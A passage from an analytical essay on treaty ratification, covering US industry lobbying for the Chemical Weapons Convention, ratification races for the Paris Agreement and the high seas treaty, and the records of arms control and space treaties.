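By joining late, the United States would also have lost influence over the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections. Leklem explains in *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party* that the member states were to hold their first conference on 6 May, a week after the deadline, and appoint a director general and an Executive Council. Members share out the council's 41 seats by region and partly by the size of each country's chemical industry, so the United States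 could expect a seat, but only if it was a party to the treaty. The organisation could also hire only citizens of member states, so there would have been no American inspectors.

The conference mattered to companies too, because an absent American delegation could not vote on rules that would affect them. In the hearing record *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that the delegates were about to approve exemptions for several industries. They also had to decide how much of a listed chemical a product could contain before the rules applied to its manufacturer. The proposed limit for Schedule 3 chemicals was 30 per cent, which would exempt most makers of soap, cosmetics and food.

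### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

In March 1997 a chemical executive said senators acted surprised whenever he came to lobby for the Chemical Weapons Convention (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*). Their surprise was reasonable, because the treaty would regulate his industry and let foreign inspectors into its plants.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association was the main lobby for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 193 member companies had more than 90 per cent of US capacity to produce basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. In a letter that appears in the federation's *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president, Fred Webber, told the Senate that the industry had export sales of $60 billion and would lose "hundreds of millions"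 in overseas sales if the United States stayed out.

That loss is smaller than it sounds. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant $900 million, the share of exports at risk would be:

$900 million ÷ $60 billion = 1.5 per cent

Webber was trying to persuade senators, so he had no reason to understate the figure. Much of the loss would also have come later, because the ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties was three years away. Until then, American exporters would mainly have faced extra paperwork, which might have led some customers to switch to suppliers in member countries.

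A loss of this size could still persuade companies to support the treaty because they expected compliance to cost them little. Webber testified that the industry had at first shared many of the opponents' worries, especially about trade secrets. Companies then helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping and tested them repeatedly, he explained in the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*.

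The resulting rules demanded fairly little of most firms. Biden said that about 2,000 American companies would have obligations and that nine in ten of them would only have to fill in a short form. A plant making Schedule 3 chemicals had to report only if it made more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors could visit at most 20 such plants in a country each year. During a surprise inspection, companies could cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which areas inspectors saw.

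Estimates of how many companies the rules would reach varied widely, mostly for Schedule 3 chemicals, which carried the lightest duties. Biden counted about 100 plants with Schedule 3 obligations, while FindLaw gave a government estimate of about 1,000 firms that made or used these chemicals above the threshold. The estimates for Schedule 1 were much closer, at 11 plants and about 10 companies.

Large companies may also have had a competitive reason to accept regulation. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who opposed the treaty, argued that big firms cope well with bureaucracy and that this helps keep smaller competitors out of the market.

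But smaller firms were less opposed to the convention than his argument would suggest. A second trade association, whose more than 260 members were typically small businesses, supported ratification. An official of the main small-business federation said that the federation did not oppose the treaty and no longer expected it to affect its members. A White House group promoting the treaty collected these statements, so they are not a balanced sample of business opinion, but they do show that the opponents did not speak for all small businesses.

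### The opponents' case

Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. At a hearing on 15 April 1997 he said that the manufacturers' association represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. He thought most of those companies had never heard of the treaty. He also warned that foreign inspectors would search American businesses without a criminal warrant and steal their secrets.

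Other objections concerned security. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Baker Spring argued that giving up chemical weapons would leave the United States less able to deter countries that kept them. He said cheating would be hard to detect, and quoted James Woolsey, a former director of central intelligence, who had told the Senate he could not have high confidence in catching small violations. Spring said punishing cheats would also be hard, because China and Russia could veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. He also feared that a clause on peaceful cooperation would help hostile governments acquire chemical technology.

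He called the deadline "artificial" and accused the Clinton administration of inventing it to rush the Senate. He pointed out that the United States could ratify at any time after 29 April. The administration replied with a paper titled "The April 29 deadline is real", which appears in a Federation of American Scientists document list.

Spring was right about the law, since a state that ratified late would still become a party thirty days after depositing its ratification. He was also mostly right about trade. The United States could have joined as late as the end of 1997 and still avoided the Schedule 2 ban. But the administration's date followed from the treaty's text and Hungary's ratification, and missing it would have meant missing the conference on 6 May, where the members chose the first council and settled some of the rules for industry.

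The deadline probably had its greatest effect on the Senate's timetable. Without one, opponents could have delayed the treaty indefinitely instead of having to defeat it, as they have done with the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

### The Senate vote

Before there was any deadline, Senate leaders scheduled a vote for mid-September 1996, but the treaty's supporters postponed it because they were unsure of winning. Bob Dole, then the Republican candidate for president, had come out against the treaty. Hungary's ratification started the 180-day countdown about seven weeks later.

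By April 1997 the White House and Republican leaders had agreed on a way to get the treaty out of Helms's committee. The Senate would vote on a resolution Helms had written, with 33 conditions. Both sides accepted 28 in advance. The other five would have kept the United States out or caused serious disputes with other members, and the Senate could remove each by a simple majority. One would have made the country wait until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had joined, and another would have made it wait for Russia.

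Clinton made a further concession by agreeing to merge the government's arms control agency into the State Department. He also promised the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to withdraw from the convention if other states abused its clauses on technical cooperation and that abuse endangered supreme American interests. Dole reversed his position on 23 April. The next day the Senate removed all five disputed conditions and approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. Clinton deposited the ratification on 25 April, four days before the deadline.

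Twelve more states, including China and South Korea, followed in those four days, bringing the number of original parties to 87. But Russia's parliament, citing the cost, did not approve the treaty by the deadline, and Russia joined only in November.

Industry support alone cannot explain American ratification. The manufacturers' association had supported the convention for more than a decade, including in September 1996, when the treaty seemed likely to fail. By April 1997 the election was over, the Senate had a deadline, and the White House had made concessions. In Leklem's account, Lott, whose support helped bring in newer Republican senators, cited the advice of military commanders and the information the United States would gain from the treaty, but not exports.

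Still, the margin was small. The treaty needed 67 votes and got 74, so it would have failed if eight of its supporters had switched. If the largest chemical companies had opposed it, supporters would have had a much harder time answering Helms's warnings about the burden on business, and opponents might have found eight more votes fairly easily.

The concessions also limited inspections in the United States. One of the 28 conditions barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the country to laboratories abroad. The law that Congress passed in October 1998 to implement the treaty allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which the convention does not permit. The Congressional Research Service reports that the convention's supporters feared other countries would copy these exceptions.

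### Can treaty design create an industry constituency?

The convention's negotiators influenced what chemical companies stood to gain and lose. They let companies help write the inspection rules, which made joining less burdensome. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so companies there would lose business. Biden noted that the United States had insisted on these trade penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush. American companies later cited the penalties when they lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention.

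The government also spent money on winning companies over. *CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995), a report for the US arms control agency, included material for a video. This suggests that officials did not expect the trade rules alone to persuade companies. Helms's claim that thousands of firms knew nothing about the treaty suggests that the outreach had limited reach.

But much of the constituency existed before the treaty did. By February 1997 the manufacturers' association had supported a convention for more than ten years, so its support began well before negotiators finished the text in 1992. The final trade rules and the deadline therefore cannot have created that support, but they gave the association a reason to lobby hard and a date by which it had to succeed.

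The industry was also unusually easy to win over. It exported a lot, so it had foreign customers to lose, and one association could represent nearly all of the country's basic chemical production. It gave up almost nothing, because the US government and its contractors made nearly all of the country's Schedule 1 chemicals. A penalty worth about 1 per cent of exports might be enough to win companies' support for a treaty that bans something they hardly sell, but probably not for one that restricts their main product.

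Treaty design can win over companies with more to lose, as when the ozone treaty's trade ban threatened South Korea's electronics exports. But these exporters were also an established industry that their government could not easily ignore. In both cases, negotiators changed the interests of companies that already had money and political influence.

It is harder to see how negotiators could have built support for the migrant workers convention. They might have offered employers in member countries easier access to foreign workers, giving an influential group a reason to support ratification. But that would also have given voters who wanted less immigration another reason to oppose it.

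## Competition to ratify first

In a ratification race, states hurry because they gain something by ratifying early or by a certain date. The Chemical Weapons Convention's April 1997 deadline gave the United States such a reason, because ratifying late would have denied it a place at the members' first meeting. Governments can respond to this kind of incentive even when no group at home is pressing them to ratify. When dozens of states ratify within a few weeks, the dates may suggest a race, but they don't show what the states wanted or whether they were competing.

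### Four explanations for a burst of ratifications

Some governments may want the prestige of being first to ratify a treaty. Only one state can be first, but campaigners can offer prestige to more states by praising the first in each region or the first forty in the world.

Other states may want something that only early members get. The clearest example is hosting the treaty's secretariat, the permanent office that organises its meetings, because only one bid can win. But every state that joins in time gets a vote at the first meeting of the parties, so states that want a vote are trying to meet a deadline more than to beat each other.

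A government may also ratify a treaty because its peers have. It may be embarrassed to lag behind them, as in the norm cascade, or assume that a neighbour with similar interests has already studied the treaty and found it acceptable.

A shared deadline can produce the same burst of ratifications as competition, even if no government cares what the others do. Many people file their tax returns in the week before they are due, without competing with their neighbours or copying them.

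| Explanation | What the dates should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | A few very early ratifications, then a lull | States still hurry after others have taken the distinctions |
| Benefits for early members | A rush before the cut-off, led by states that care about the decisions at stake | States hurry just as much when latecomers get the same benefits |
| Imitation | States follow their neighbours or allies after a delay, at any time of year | Neighbours all ratify on the same day |
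| Shared deadline | A rush just before the date and unusually few ratifications after it | The pace afterwards is no lower than it was before |

Ratification dates alone seldom show whether governments were competing to ratify first, because a single conference can offer prestige, the company of other ratifying states and a deadline at once. Changes in a government's plans are better evidence. If a parliament had scheduled a vote on a treaty for the following year and then moved it forward, something must have prompted the change.

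### How the Paris Agreement reached its thresholds

The Paris Agreement on climate change requires each party to prepare its own plan for limiting emissions and to strengthen it every five years. The agreement would take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of world emissions, had ratified it.

Hardly anyone expected the Paris Agreement to enter into force within a year. Yeo (2016) reports in *Paris Agreement on climate change to ‘enter into force’* that, until the penultimate draft, the text had no option for the agreement to take effect before 2020. Removing that start date allowed early ratifications to bring the agreement into force early, though it gave no state a new reason to ratify. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, governments that ratified quickly still had to wait for the date in the text.

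The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, gave governments a series of public occasions to join the Paris Agreement. A group of mostly small island states ratified it on 22 April 2016, the first day they could. The United States and China joined together on 3 September, and Ban received their documents in Hangzhou, China, where leaders of the G20 group of large economies were about to meet (Harvey, 2016, *U.S., China Formally Join Paris Agreement*). Ban had also scheduled a ceremony for 21 September, during the UN General Assembly, and the agreement passed 55 parties that day.

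The emissions condition took two weeks longer to meet. The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) lists countries' official shares of world emissions in *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*. The figures come from each country's latest report to the UN, and some of these were already old. China's dated from 2005 and India's from 2000. The list gave China 20.09 per cent and the United States 17.89, or 37.98 together. Yeo points out that up-to-date figures would have given them 42 per cent and made the threshold easier to reach.

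By 4 October the agreement had 63 parties with 52.11 per cent of emissions, according to the research institute IISD (2016). The next day ten countries and the European Union deposited their ratifications, as listed in the United Nations' *Note to correspondents in response to questions about the deposit of instruments* (2016). The official list counts EU emissions through the member states, so the Union's own deposit added nothing to the total. The ten countries were Austria, Bolivia, Canada, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Nepal, Portugal and Slovakia, and their shares add up to 6.71 per cent:

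52.11 + 6.71 = 58.82 per cent

A ratification was pivotal that day if the total would have been below 55 per cent without it.

| Left out | Share of emissions | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.95 | 56.87 |
| Germany | 2.56 | 56.26 |
| India | 4.10 | 54.72 |
| The seven EU members together | 4.57 | 54.25 |
| United States | 17.89 | 40.93 |
| China | 20.09 | 38.73 |

India was pivotal. The seven EU members were pivotal as a group, but not individually. They affected the date more than the outcome, because without them the total would have been 0.75 points short, and either Japan (3.79) or South Korea (1.85) could have made up the difference a little later.

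The joint step by the United States and China mattered much more. If both had stayed out, the remaining countries would have accounted for only 62.02 per cent of emissions, including Russia's 7.53 per cent. Without Russia, they could have reached at most 54.49 per cent, so Russia could have blocked the agreement by itself. Once the two largest emitters had joined, no other country could block it alone.

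### Why governments hurried in 2016

The American election of 8 November 2016 gave supporters of the Paris Agreement one reason to hurry, because the Republican candidate, Donald Trump, had promised to withdraw. A party cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect and must then wait another year. Because the agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, the United States could not leave before 4 November 2020.

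The US presidential election was mainly a political deadline. The new president would not take office until 20 January 2017, so the agreement would have had almost the same legal protection if it had taken effect in December. Governments may have feared that others would hesitate if Trump won, or they may simply have wanted the matter settled before the vote.

A UN climate conference also opened in Marrakech on 7 November. With the agreement in force, its parties would hold their first meeting there, and only countries that had ratified could take part in the meeting's decisions. Yeo reports that many countries worried about being left out, especially because the parties still had to write most of the detailed rules. The parties suspended the meeting, as France and Morocco had suggested, so that every country could keep working on the rules. The penalty for ratifying late was therefore small,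 much as the threatened ban on South Korean electronics was never imposed, but governments had to decide before they knew that.

Because the election and the conference were a day apart, the ratification dates cannot show which of them mattered more.

The European Union provides the best evidence that other countries' ratifications had an effect, because it changed its procedure. The EU and its member states usually deposit their ratifications of such agreements together, after every national parliament has finished, and most observers thought this would make the EU too slow. For the Paris Agreement, EU governments agreed on 30 September 2016 to go ahead without waiting for the rest, and the European Parliament approved the agreement on 4 October (European Sources Online, *European Parliament endorses ratification of the Paris climate agreement*, 2016). The EU deposited its ratification the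 next day with only the seven members that were ready (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU triggers entry into force of global climate agreement*).

The EU seems to have changed its usual procedure because the agreement could otherwise have taken effect without it. India had ratified on 2 October, and with Canada about to follow, the agreement needed less than one more percentage point from anyone. Missing the start would have embarrassed governments that saw themselves as leaders on climate change, and it would have left them out of the decisions in Marrakech. The change of procedure does not show which of these motives mattered more. It also does not show that the race persuaded the EU to join, because the EU had long wanted a climate agreement and was going to ratify anyway.

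India was less eager at first, and in September it opposed putting a ratification deadline in the G20's joint statement. It ratified less than a month later, on Gandhi's birthday, so the anniversary may have influenced the exact date as much as other governments' actions did. Russia said it would not speed up ratification just to catch up with other countries, and it did not join until 2019.

### Why the Kyoto Protocol took seven years

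The Kyoto Protocol had a similar double threshold, but its emissions condition counted only industrialised countries' emissions, of which the United States accounted for 36.1 per cent and Russia 17.4 per cent. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the other industrialised countries accounted for 63.9 per cent and could not reach the required 55 per cent without Russia.

| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
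|---|---|---|
| Emissions that counted | Industrialised countries' CO₂ in 1990 | All countries' latest reported emissions |
| United States' share | 36.1% | 17.89% |
| Russia's share | 17.4% | 7.53% |
| Share left if both stayed out | 46.5% | 74.58% |
| Time from adoption to 55 parties | 53 months | 9 months |
| Time from adoption to meeting both conditions | 83 months | 10 months |

Russia used its position to bargain over joining the World Trade Organization. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia's entry, and President Putin said that Russia would move faster to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Russia ratified it that November, and it took effect ninety days later.

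The emissions condition accounts for only part of Kyoto's delay, although it is the usual explanation. Kyoto took almost four and a half years to gather 55 parties, so even without the condition it would have taken about five times as long as Paris.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what the treaties required. The cost of meeting Kyoto's binding targets depended on rules for counting forests and trading emission permits, which governments did not finish until November 2001. A country that ratified before then did not know how much meeting its target would cost. Under Paris, each country chose its own target, so unfinished rules could not raise its costs by nearly as much. Governments could therefore treat the unfinished rules as a reason to join early and help write them.

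President Obama joined Paris by executive agreement, while Kyoto would have needed approval from two thirds of the Senate, which had voted 95–0 in July 1997 against the kind of treaty Kyoto became.

This explanation does not fit developing countries well. They had no targets under Kyoto, so ratifying required little of them, yet they did not rush to join. Perhaps they had no reason to hurry, since Kyoto's targets applied to 2008 to 2012 and a country that waited until 2002 missed very little.

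Many governments wanted the Kyoto Protocol in force by the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg in August 2002, and both the EU and Japan ratified it in the three months before the summit. Russia did not, so the protocol was not in force by then. A deadline can lead governments that have already decided to join to ratify sooner, but it also gives more bargaining power to a government that is holding out for a better offer.

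### The race for the high seas treaty

The high seas treaty provides for protected areas in waters beyond national control and for sharing the benefits of discoveries from marine life there. It also requires countries to assess the environmental effects of new activities in those waters. To take effect, it needed ratification by any sixty states, whatever the size of their fishing fleets, followed by a 120-day wait.

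Palau ratified first, in January 2024. It was also among the first five countries to ratify the Kigali Amendment, so it may value a reputation for ratifying early. But small island states also have more to gain from ocean and climate treaties than most countries, and often less to give up, which can explain their eagerness without rivalry.

Other countries were slow to follow. By June 2024 only seven had ratified, according to SeafoodSource's *UN High Seas Treaty edges closer to coming into force*. The High Seas Alliance, a coalition of environmental groups, ran a public campaign called the "Race for Ratification" to reach sixty ratifications by the end of the UN Ocean Conference in Nice in June 2025.

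The table combines totals from several sources. The later ones may include the EU, which does not count towards the sixty.

| Date | Ratifications | New ratifications per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 7 | 0.8 (since opening) |
| Late April 2025 | 21 | 1.3 |
| Eve of the Nice conference, June 2025 | 31 | About 7 |
| End of the Nice conference, 13 June 2025 | 50 | 19 in five days |
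| 19 September 2025 | 61 | 3.4 |
| 17 January 2026 (entry into force) | 83 | 5.6 |
| 2 April 2026 | 88 | 2.0 |
| 26 November 2026 | Over 100 | At least 1.5 |

The April 2025 figure comes from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–25 April 2025* (2025), the June figure from High Seas Alliance's *UNOC 3 Highlights* (2025), and the January figure from The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?*. Morocco and Sierra Leone brought the treaty past sixty ratifications on the same day in September, according to UN Geneva's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold*.

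The campaign fell ten ratifications short of its target, but the conference clearly affected when countries ratified. States had been joining at a rate of little more than one a month, then about thirty joined in seven weeks. The EU and six of its members deposited their ratifications on 28 May, "ahead of" the conference, according to EEAS's *EU leads global efforts to protect high seas biodiversity* (2025).

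The bunching somewhat exaggerates the effect, because it can include ratifications that the ceremony delayed as well as those it sped up. For example, a government that finishes its domestic procedure in March may keep the document until June so that a minister can deliver it on camera.

After the Nice conference, the pace of ratification fell only to 3.4 a month, more than twice the previous year's rate. If the conference had only moved ratifications forward by a few months, the pace should have dropped below that earlier rate. Something besides the conference must have kept governments ratifying quickly.

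Part of the answer is that many countries had already planned to ratify. In Nice, President Macron of France said that five more countries would ratify immediately, fifteen had committed to dates after the conference, and fifteen more had promised to finish by the end of the year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Taming the High Seas*. Added to the fifty, these would make 85, close to the 83 the treaty had when it took effect in January. The countries may not all be the same, but the similar totals suggest that much of the later surge was already planned in June.

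### The campaign's organisers and money

Governments supported the campaign from the start, as they did the landmine campaign. An event in Nice on "accelerating the race for ratification" had twelve government organisers, including the EU, France, Chile, Palau and Nigeria, according to the United Nations' *Celebrating High Seas Action* (2025). They organised it with the Alliance, two other conservation bodies and the ocean programme of Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's foundation. The foundation's role in the event does not prove that it paid for the wider campaign, and the Alliance's budget for the race is unclear.

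The EU's contribution is better documented. TRT World's *UN members secure historic ocean protection treaty* reports that the EU pledged $42 million in March 2023, as negotiators agreed the text, to help countries ratify the treaty and begin carrying it out. The pledge was about 155 times the MacArthur Foundation's three grants to the landmine campaign, but the sums are not fully comparable because the EU's money also covered work after ratification.

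The money may have been especially useful to countries that wanted to join but lacked officials to prepare the paperwork. World Fishing's *18 more countries ratify High Seas Treaty at UNOC3* lists Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Tuvalu, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands among the countries that deposited their ratifications at a special event in Nice. All five have small civil services, but it is unclear how many would have been ready without help.

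After the sixtieth ratification, the High Seas Alliance renamed its campaign. *60 to Global* asks the remaining governments to join and displays a countdown to the first meeting of the parties.

### The first meeting and the secretariat

That meeting is scheduled for 11 to 22 January 2027 in New York, and only states that have ratified in time can vote there. The preparatory talks ended in April 2026 without agreement on the rules of procedure or the financial rules, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026), so the first meeting has to settle them. States have more reason to ratify early when negotiators leave more for the first meeting to decide.

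The parties will also choose the host of the secretariat. Belgium and Chile had been competing for it when China proposed the port city of Xiamen on 16 January 2026, the day before the treaty took effect. AFP's *China bids to host secretariat of new high seas treaty* (2026) called the bid a surprise. In November, Belgium and Chile merged their bids. Valparaíso would host the secretariat, and Brussels would run the treaty's information exchange and host meetings of its smaller bodies, according to Reuters' *Chile, Belgium join forces in bid to host UN biodiversity secretariat*.

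China has offered a free fifteen-storey building and $3 million for a voluntary fund, according to allAfrica's *Ile Maurice*. Chinese commentators object that the treaty provides for a single host. In Global Times' *Selection of BBNJ Secretariat should reflect the interests of developing nations*, one compares the joint bid to colonialism.

The contest can explain few ratifications directly, because only three countries bid. It could have an indirect effect, because each bidder has a reason to encourage friendly countries to ratify before January. The preparatory talks recommended a secret ballot if the parties cannot agree, with a two-thirds majority needed to win. If 100 parties vote, a bidder needs 67 votes, and 34 can block it. But ratifications did not speed up after the bids appeared, and the pace between April and November 2026 was the lowest since early 2025.

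The prospect of a vote did not speed up ratification in South Africa. Its environment minister signed the treaty in Nice in June 2025 and urged other governments to ratify quickly. But by late November 2026 South Africa had not ratified and would probably have no vote when the meeting opened, according to Walters (2026), in *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas*. A foreign ministry that will use the vote values it more than a parliament with other business does.

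### Do states copy their peers?

Statistical studies often find that states ratify more readily when similar states have done so. Karlas, for example, found this pattern among regional neighbours. It is much harder to show that one state's ratification caused another's.

Members of a group may behave alike because they influence each other, because they were already alike, or because the same thing happened to all of them. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described the difficulty of telling these explanations apart and called it the reflection problem. For example, the states that left the landmine treaty may have copied each other, but they also faced the same threat from Russia.

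A study using yearly data could mistake the ratifications at the Nice conference for imitation. Of the eighteen countries at the special event, five were EU members, four were Pacific islands, four were in West Africa and two were in the Caribbean, so most had several neighbours that ratified in the same year. But they deposited on the same day, after months of separate work in their capitals, so they cannot have been reacting to each other's completed ratifications. Regional groups often coordinate their positions, and these countries may still have encouraged each other beforehand, but the shared date is a simpler explanation.

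The size of any peer effect matters as well as its existence. Suppose that ratifications by its neighbours doubled a state's chance of ratifying, from the usual early rate of 2.3 per cent a year to 4.6 per cent. The chance that it would ratify within five years would be:

- without the effect, 1 − 0.977⁵ ≈ 11 per cent
- with the effect, 1 − 0.954⁵ ≈ 21 per cent

Most studies would treat a doubling as a large result, yet it would leave nearly four fifths of states outside.

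A calculation with a fixed rate may understate imitation, because each new party gives the remaining states one more example to follow. But neither the high seas treaty nor the landmine treaty kept gaining members faster as it grew. Ratifications of the high seas treaty sped up before a conference and again before entry into force, then slowed when it had more parties than ever. The timing of these events fits that pattern better than imitation does.

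Researchers could test imitation more convincingly by studying cases where something unrelated to the treaty, such as a snap election, delayed ratification in one country. If its neighbours then ratified later than expected, they were probably waiting for it. If they kept to their own schedules, something other than imitation caused the countries to ratify at similar times.

### Willing and reluctant states

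Most of the states in these two races had already decided to join. The EU wanted the Paris Agreement, and the countries that deposited their ratifications in Nice mostly supported ocean protection. Racing saved months or perhaps years, which mattered for Paris because Donald Trump won the 2016 American election.

China and Japan are the most plausible exceptions. Both have large fishing fleets, and Japan had not signed the high seas treaty by June 2025. As the sixtieth ratification approached, a marine specialist quoted in PBS's *Nations ratify world's first treaty to protect marine biodiversity in international waters* warned that China, Russia and Japan could undermine the protected areas by staying out. China and Japan then joined shortly before the treaty took effect. They had good reason to want a say in its rules. The conference in Nice cannot explain their ratifications, which came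 six months after it.

Even so, they may have intended to join all along. Li Shuo of the Asia Society told Dialogue Earth that China's bid for the secretariat suggests a wider ambition to shape international institutions while the United States withdraws from them (*China enters race to host High Seas Treaty HQ*).

A vote also gives states that want to weaken a treaty a reason to join the race to ratify it, and these can include states the treaty needs. Lyn Goldsworthy, an Antarctic researcher, told Dialogue Earth that China had been reluctant to create protected areas in the seas around Antarctica and could slow things down if it gained an influential position. She was talking about the secretariat, but a vote carries the same risk.

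The United States and Russia have stayed out of the high seas treaty. The United States signed in September 2023, and President Biden sent the treaty to the Senate in December 2024, according to Syracuse Law Review's *The High Seas Treaty Takes Effect in January*. The Senate has not approved it, and by June 2025 the Trump administration was describing the treaty's conservation targets as "at odds" with its position. As a signatory, the United States can attend the first meeting as an observer but cannot vote, which matters little to a government that does not want the treaty to succeed.

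## The record of treaties on new technologies

The high seas treaty can protect some marine life without the United States and Russia. Treaties on new technologies often depend more on particular states joining, because only a few states may have the technology, and those are the ones the treaty has to restrain. In early 1963, four countries had tested nuclear weapons. A test ban joined by every other country would not have stopped any of the tests then under way. The number of parties is therefore a poor measure of such a treaty unless the necessary states are among them.

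### What makes these treaties different

Governments have trouble judging what they would give up by restricting a new technology, which can make agreement easier or harder. A government may readily renounce a weapon it does not expect to want, but refuse to renounce one that might decide a future war.

Civilian and military uses also overlap. A rocket can carry a weather satellite or a warhead, and a laboratory can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Negotiators can rarely ban a technology without losing its benefits, so they ban particular uses, which outsiders may struggle to distinguish from permitted ones.

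*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process and relies on states to report on themselves, so breaches are hard to detect. The convention could not take effect without Soviet ratification. The Soviet Union did ratify it, but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposal for verifying the ban because it feared for companies' proprietary information.

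Inspections can slow ratification by giving states with secrets a reason to stay out, but omitting inspections can also slow it, because states then have little assurance that their rivals are keeping their promises.

### Nuclear tests, space and blinding lasers

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It took effect about two months after it was signed, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had been negotiating over tests since 1958. Inspections were a major obstacle. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. Tests in the air were easier to police because they scatter radioactive dust that other countries can detect from thousands of kilometres away. In July 1963 the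 three governments left underground tests out of the treaty and finished the text in under two weeks.

Only those three governments had to ratify the treaty for it to take effect, so France and China could not delay it. Neither has ever joined, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still prevented a great deal of fallout, because its three original parties had carried out nearly all earlier atmospheric tests. It also left their weapons programmes intact, because they could still test underground, and the United States conducted more than half of its nuclear tests that way after 1963.

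The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon or planets, followed a similar course. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1966, and it took effect the following October, once five states including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it. The US Senate approved it by 88 votes to none. It now has about 118 parties, including China and India.

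Both superpowers could accept these limits easily because neither had much to lose yet. Nobody had walked on the Moon, and missiles on the ground were a more practical way to deliver nuclear weapons than bombs in orbit. The treaty also did not restrict military satellites, which both countries already relied on.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and commits its parties to create an international regime to govern mining once it becomes feasible. By 1979 some Americans expected space industry to become profitable, and the L5 Society, a group of space enthusiasts, lobbied against the agreement. The US Senate never voted on it, and the Soviet Union did not sign it.

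The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force, but getting them took four and a half years. It now has 17 parties, after Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024. None of the five countries that have landed a spacecraft intact on the Moon (the Soviet Union, the United States, China, India and Japan) has ratified it, nor has Russia. The agreement therefore does not bind any of the states most likely to mine there.

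Since 2020 the United States has offered the Artemis Accords as an alternative to the Moon Agreement. The Accords are non-binding principles that accept the mining of space resources, and about sixty countries have signed them. They have spread much faster than the Moon Agreement, partly because they need no ratification.

In October 1995, governments adopted a ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban is a protocol to an existing treaty on inhumane weapons, so an institution and a group of member states were already in place. It took effect in July 1998, six months after the twentieth state consented to it. Britain, France, Russia, China and India all joined within about four years of adoption, and the protocol now has about 110 parties.

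Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding laser weapons as a case of governments banning a weapon before any army depended on it. That is fair, but the ban also required armies to give up little. It allows lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if they blind someone by accident. The Pentagon had renounced deliberate blinding weeks before governments adopted the ban.

The United States nevertheless took more than thirteen years to join. The Senate consented in September 2008, during the burst of approvals that a State Department official credited to one committee staffer. Joining would have barely changed American policy, so the delay looks more like inattention than resistance.

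### The comprehensive test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extends the ban to underground tests. Its negotiators wanted every state that might build a bomb to join before the treaty bound anyone, so it cannot enter into force until all 44 states it names have ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

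A simple calculation shows why a long list is so risky. Suppose that each state on it has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years, and that the states decide independently. The chance that all of them ratify is:

- with 3 named states, 0.95³ ≈ 86 per cent
- with 44 named states, 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 10 per cent

In practice, the states do not decide independently. Pakistan has tied its position to India's, and China seems to be waiting for the United States. Rivals that wait for each other can block a treaty even if each would join once the other did.

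India also objected to the list. Its diplomats had said during the talks that they would not sign, and they saw the clause as an attempt to coerce them. Several governments, including Britain, China and Russia, had insisted on the clause so that they would not be bound by a ban that left India free to test, but it also gave India and every other listed state a veto.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some effect without being in force. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. After India and Pakistan tested in 1998, no country except North Korea announced a test in the next twenty-five years. But the organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect, and a state that has not ratified the treaty can resume testing without having to withdraw from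 it.

### Treaties after a nuclear accident

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping the affected country. The notification convention took effect in October 1986 and the assistance convention in February 1987. People who expect a disaster to produce a treaty often have this case in mind.

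The Chernobyl accident created the demand for a treaty requiring countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet government had announced anything, and no global treaty had required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours.

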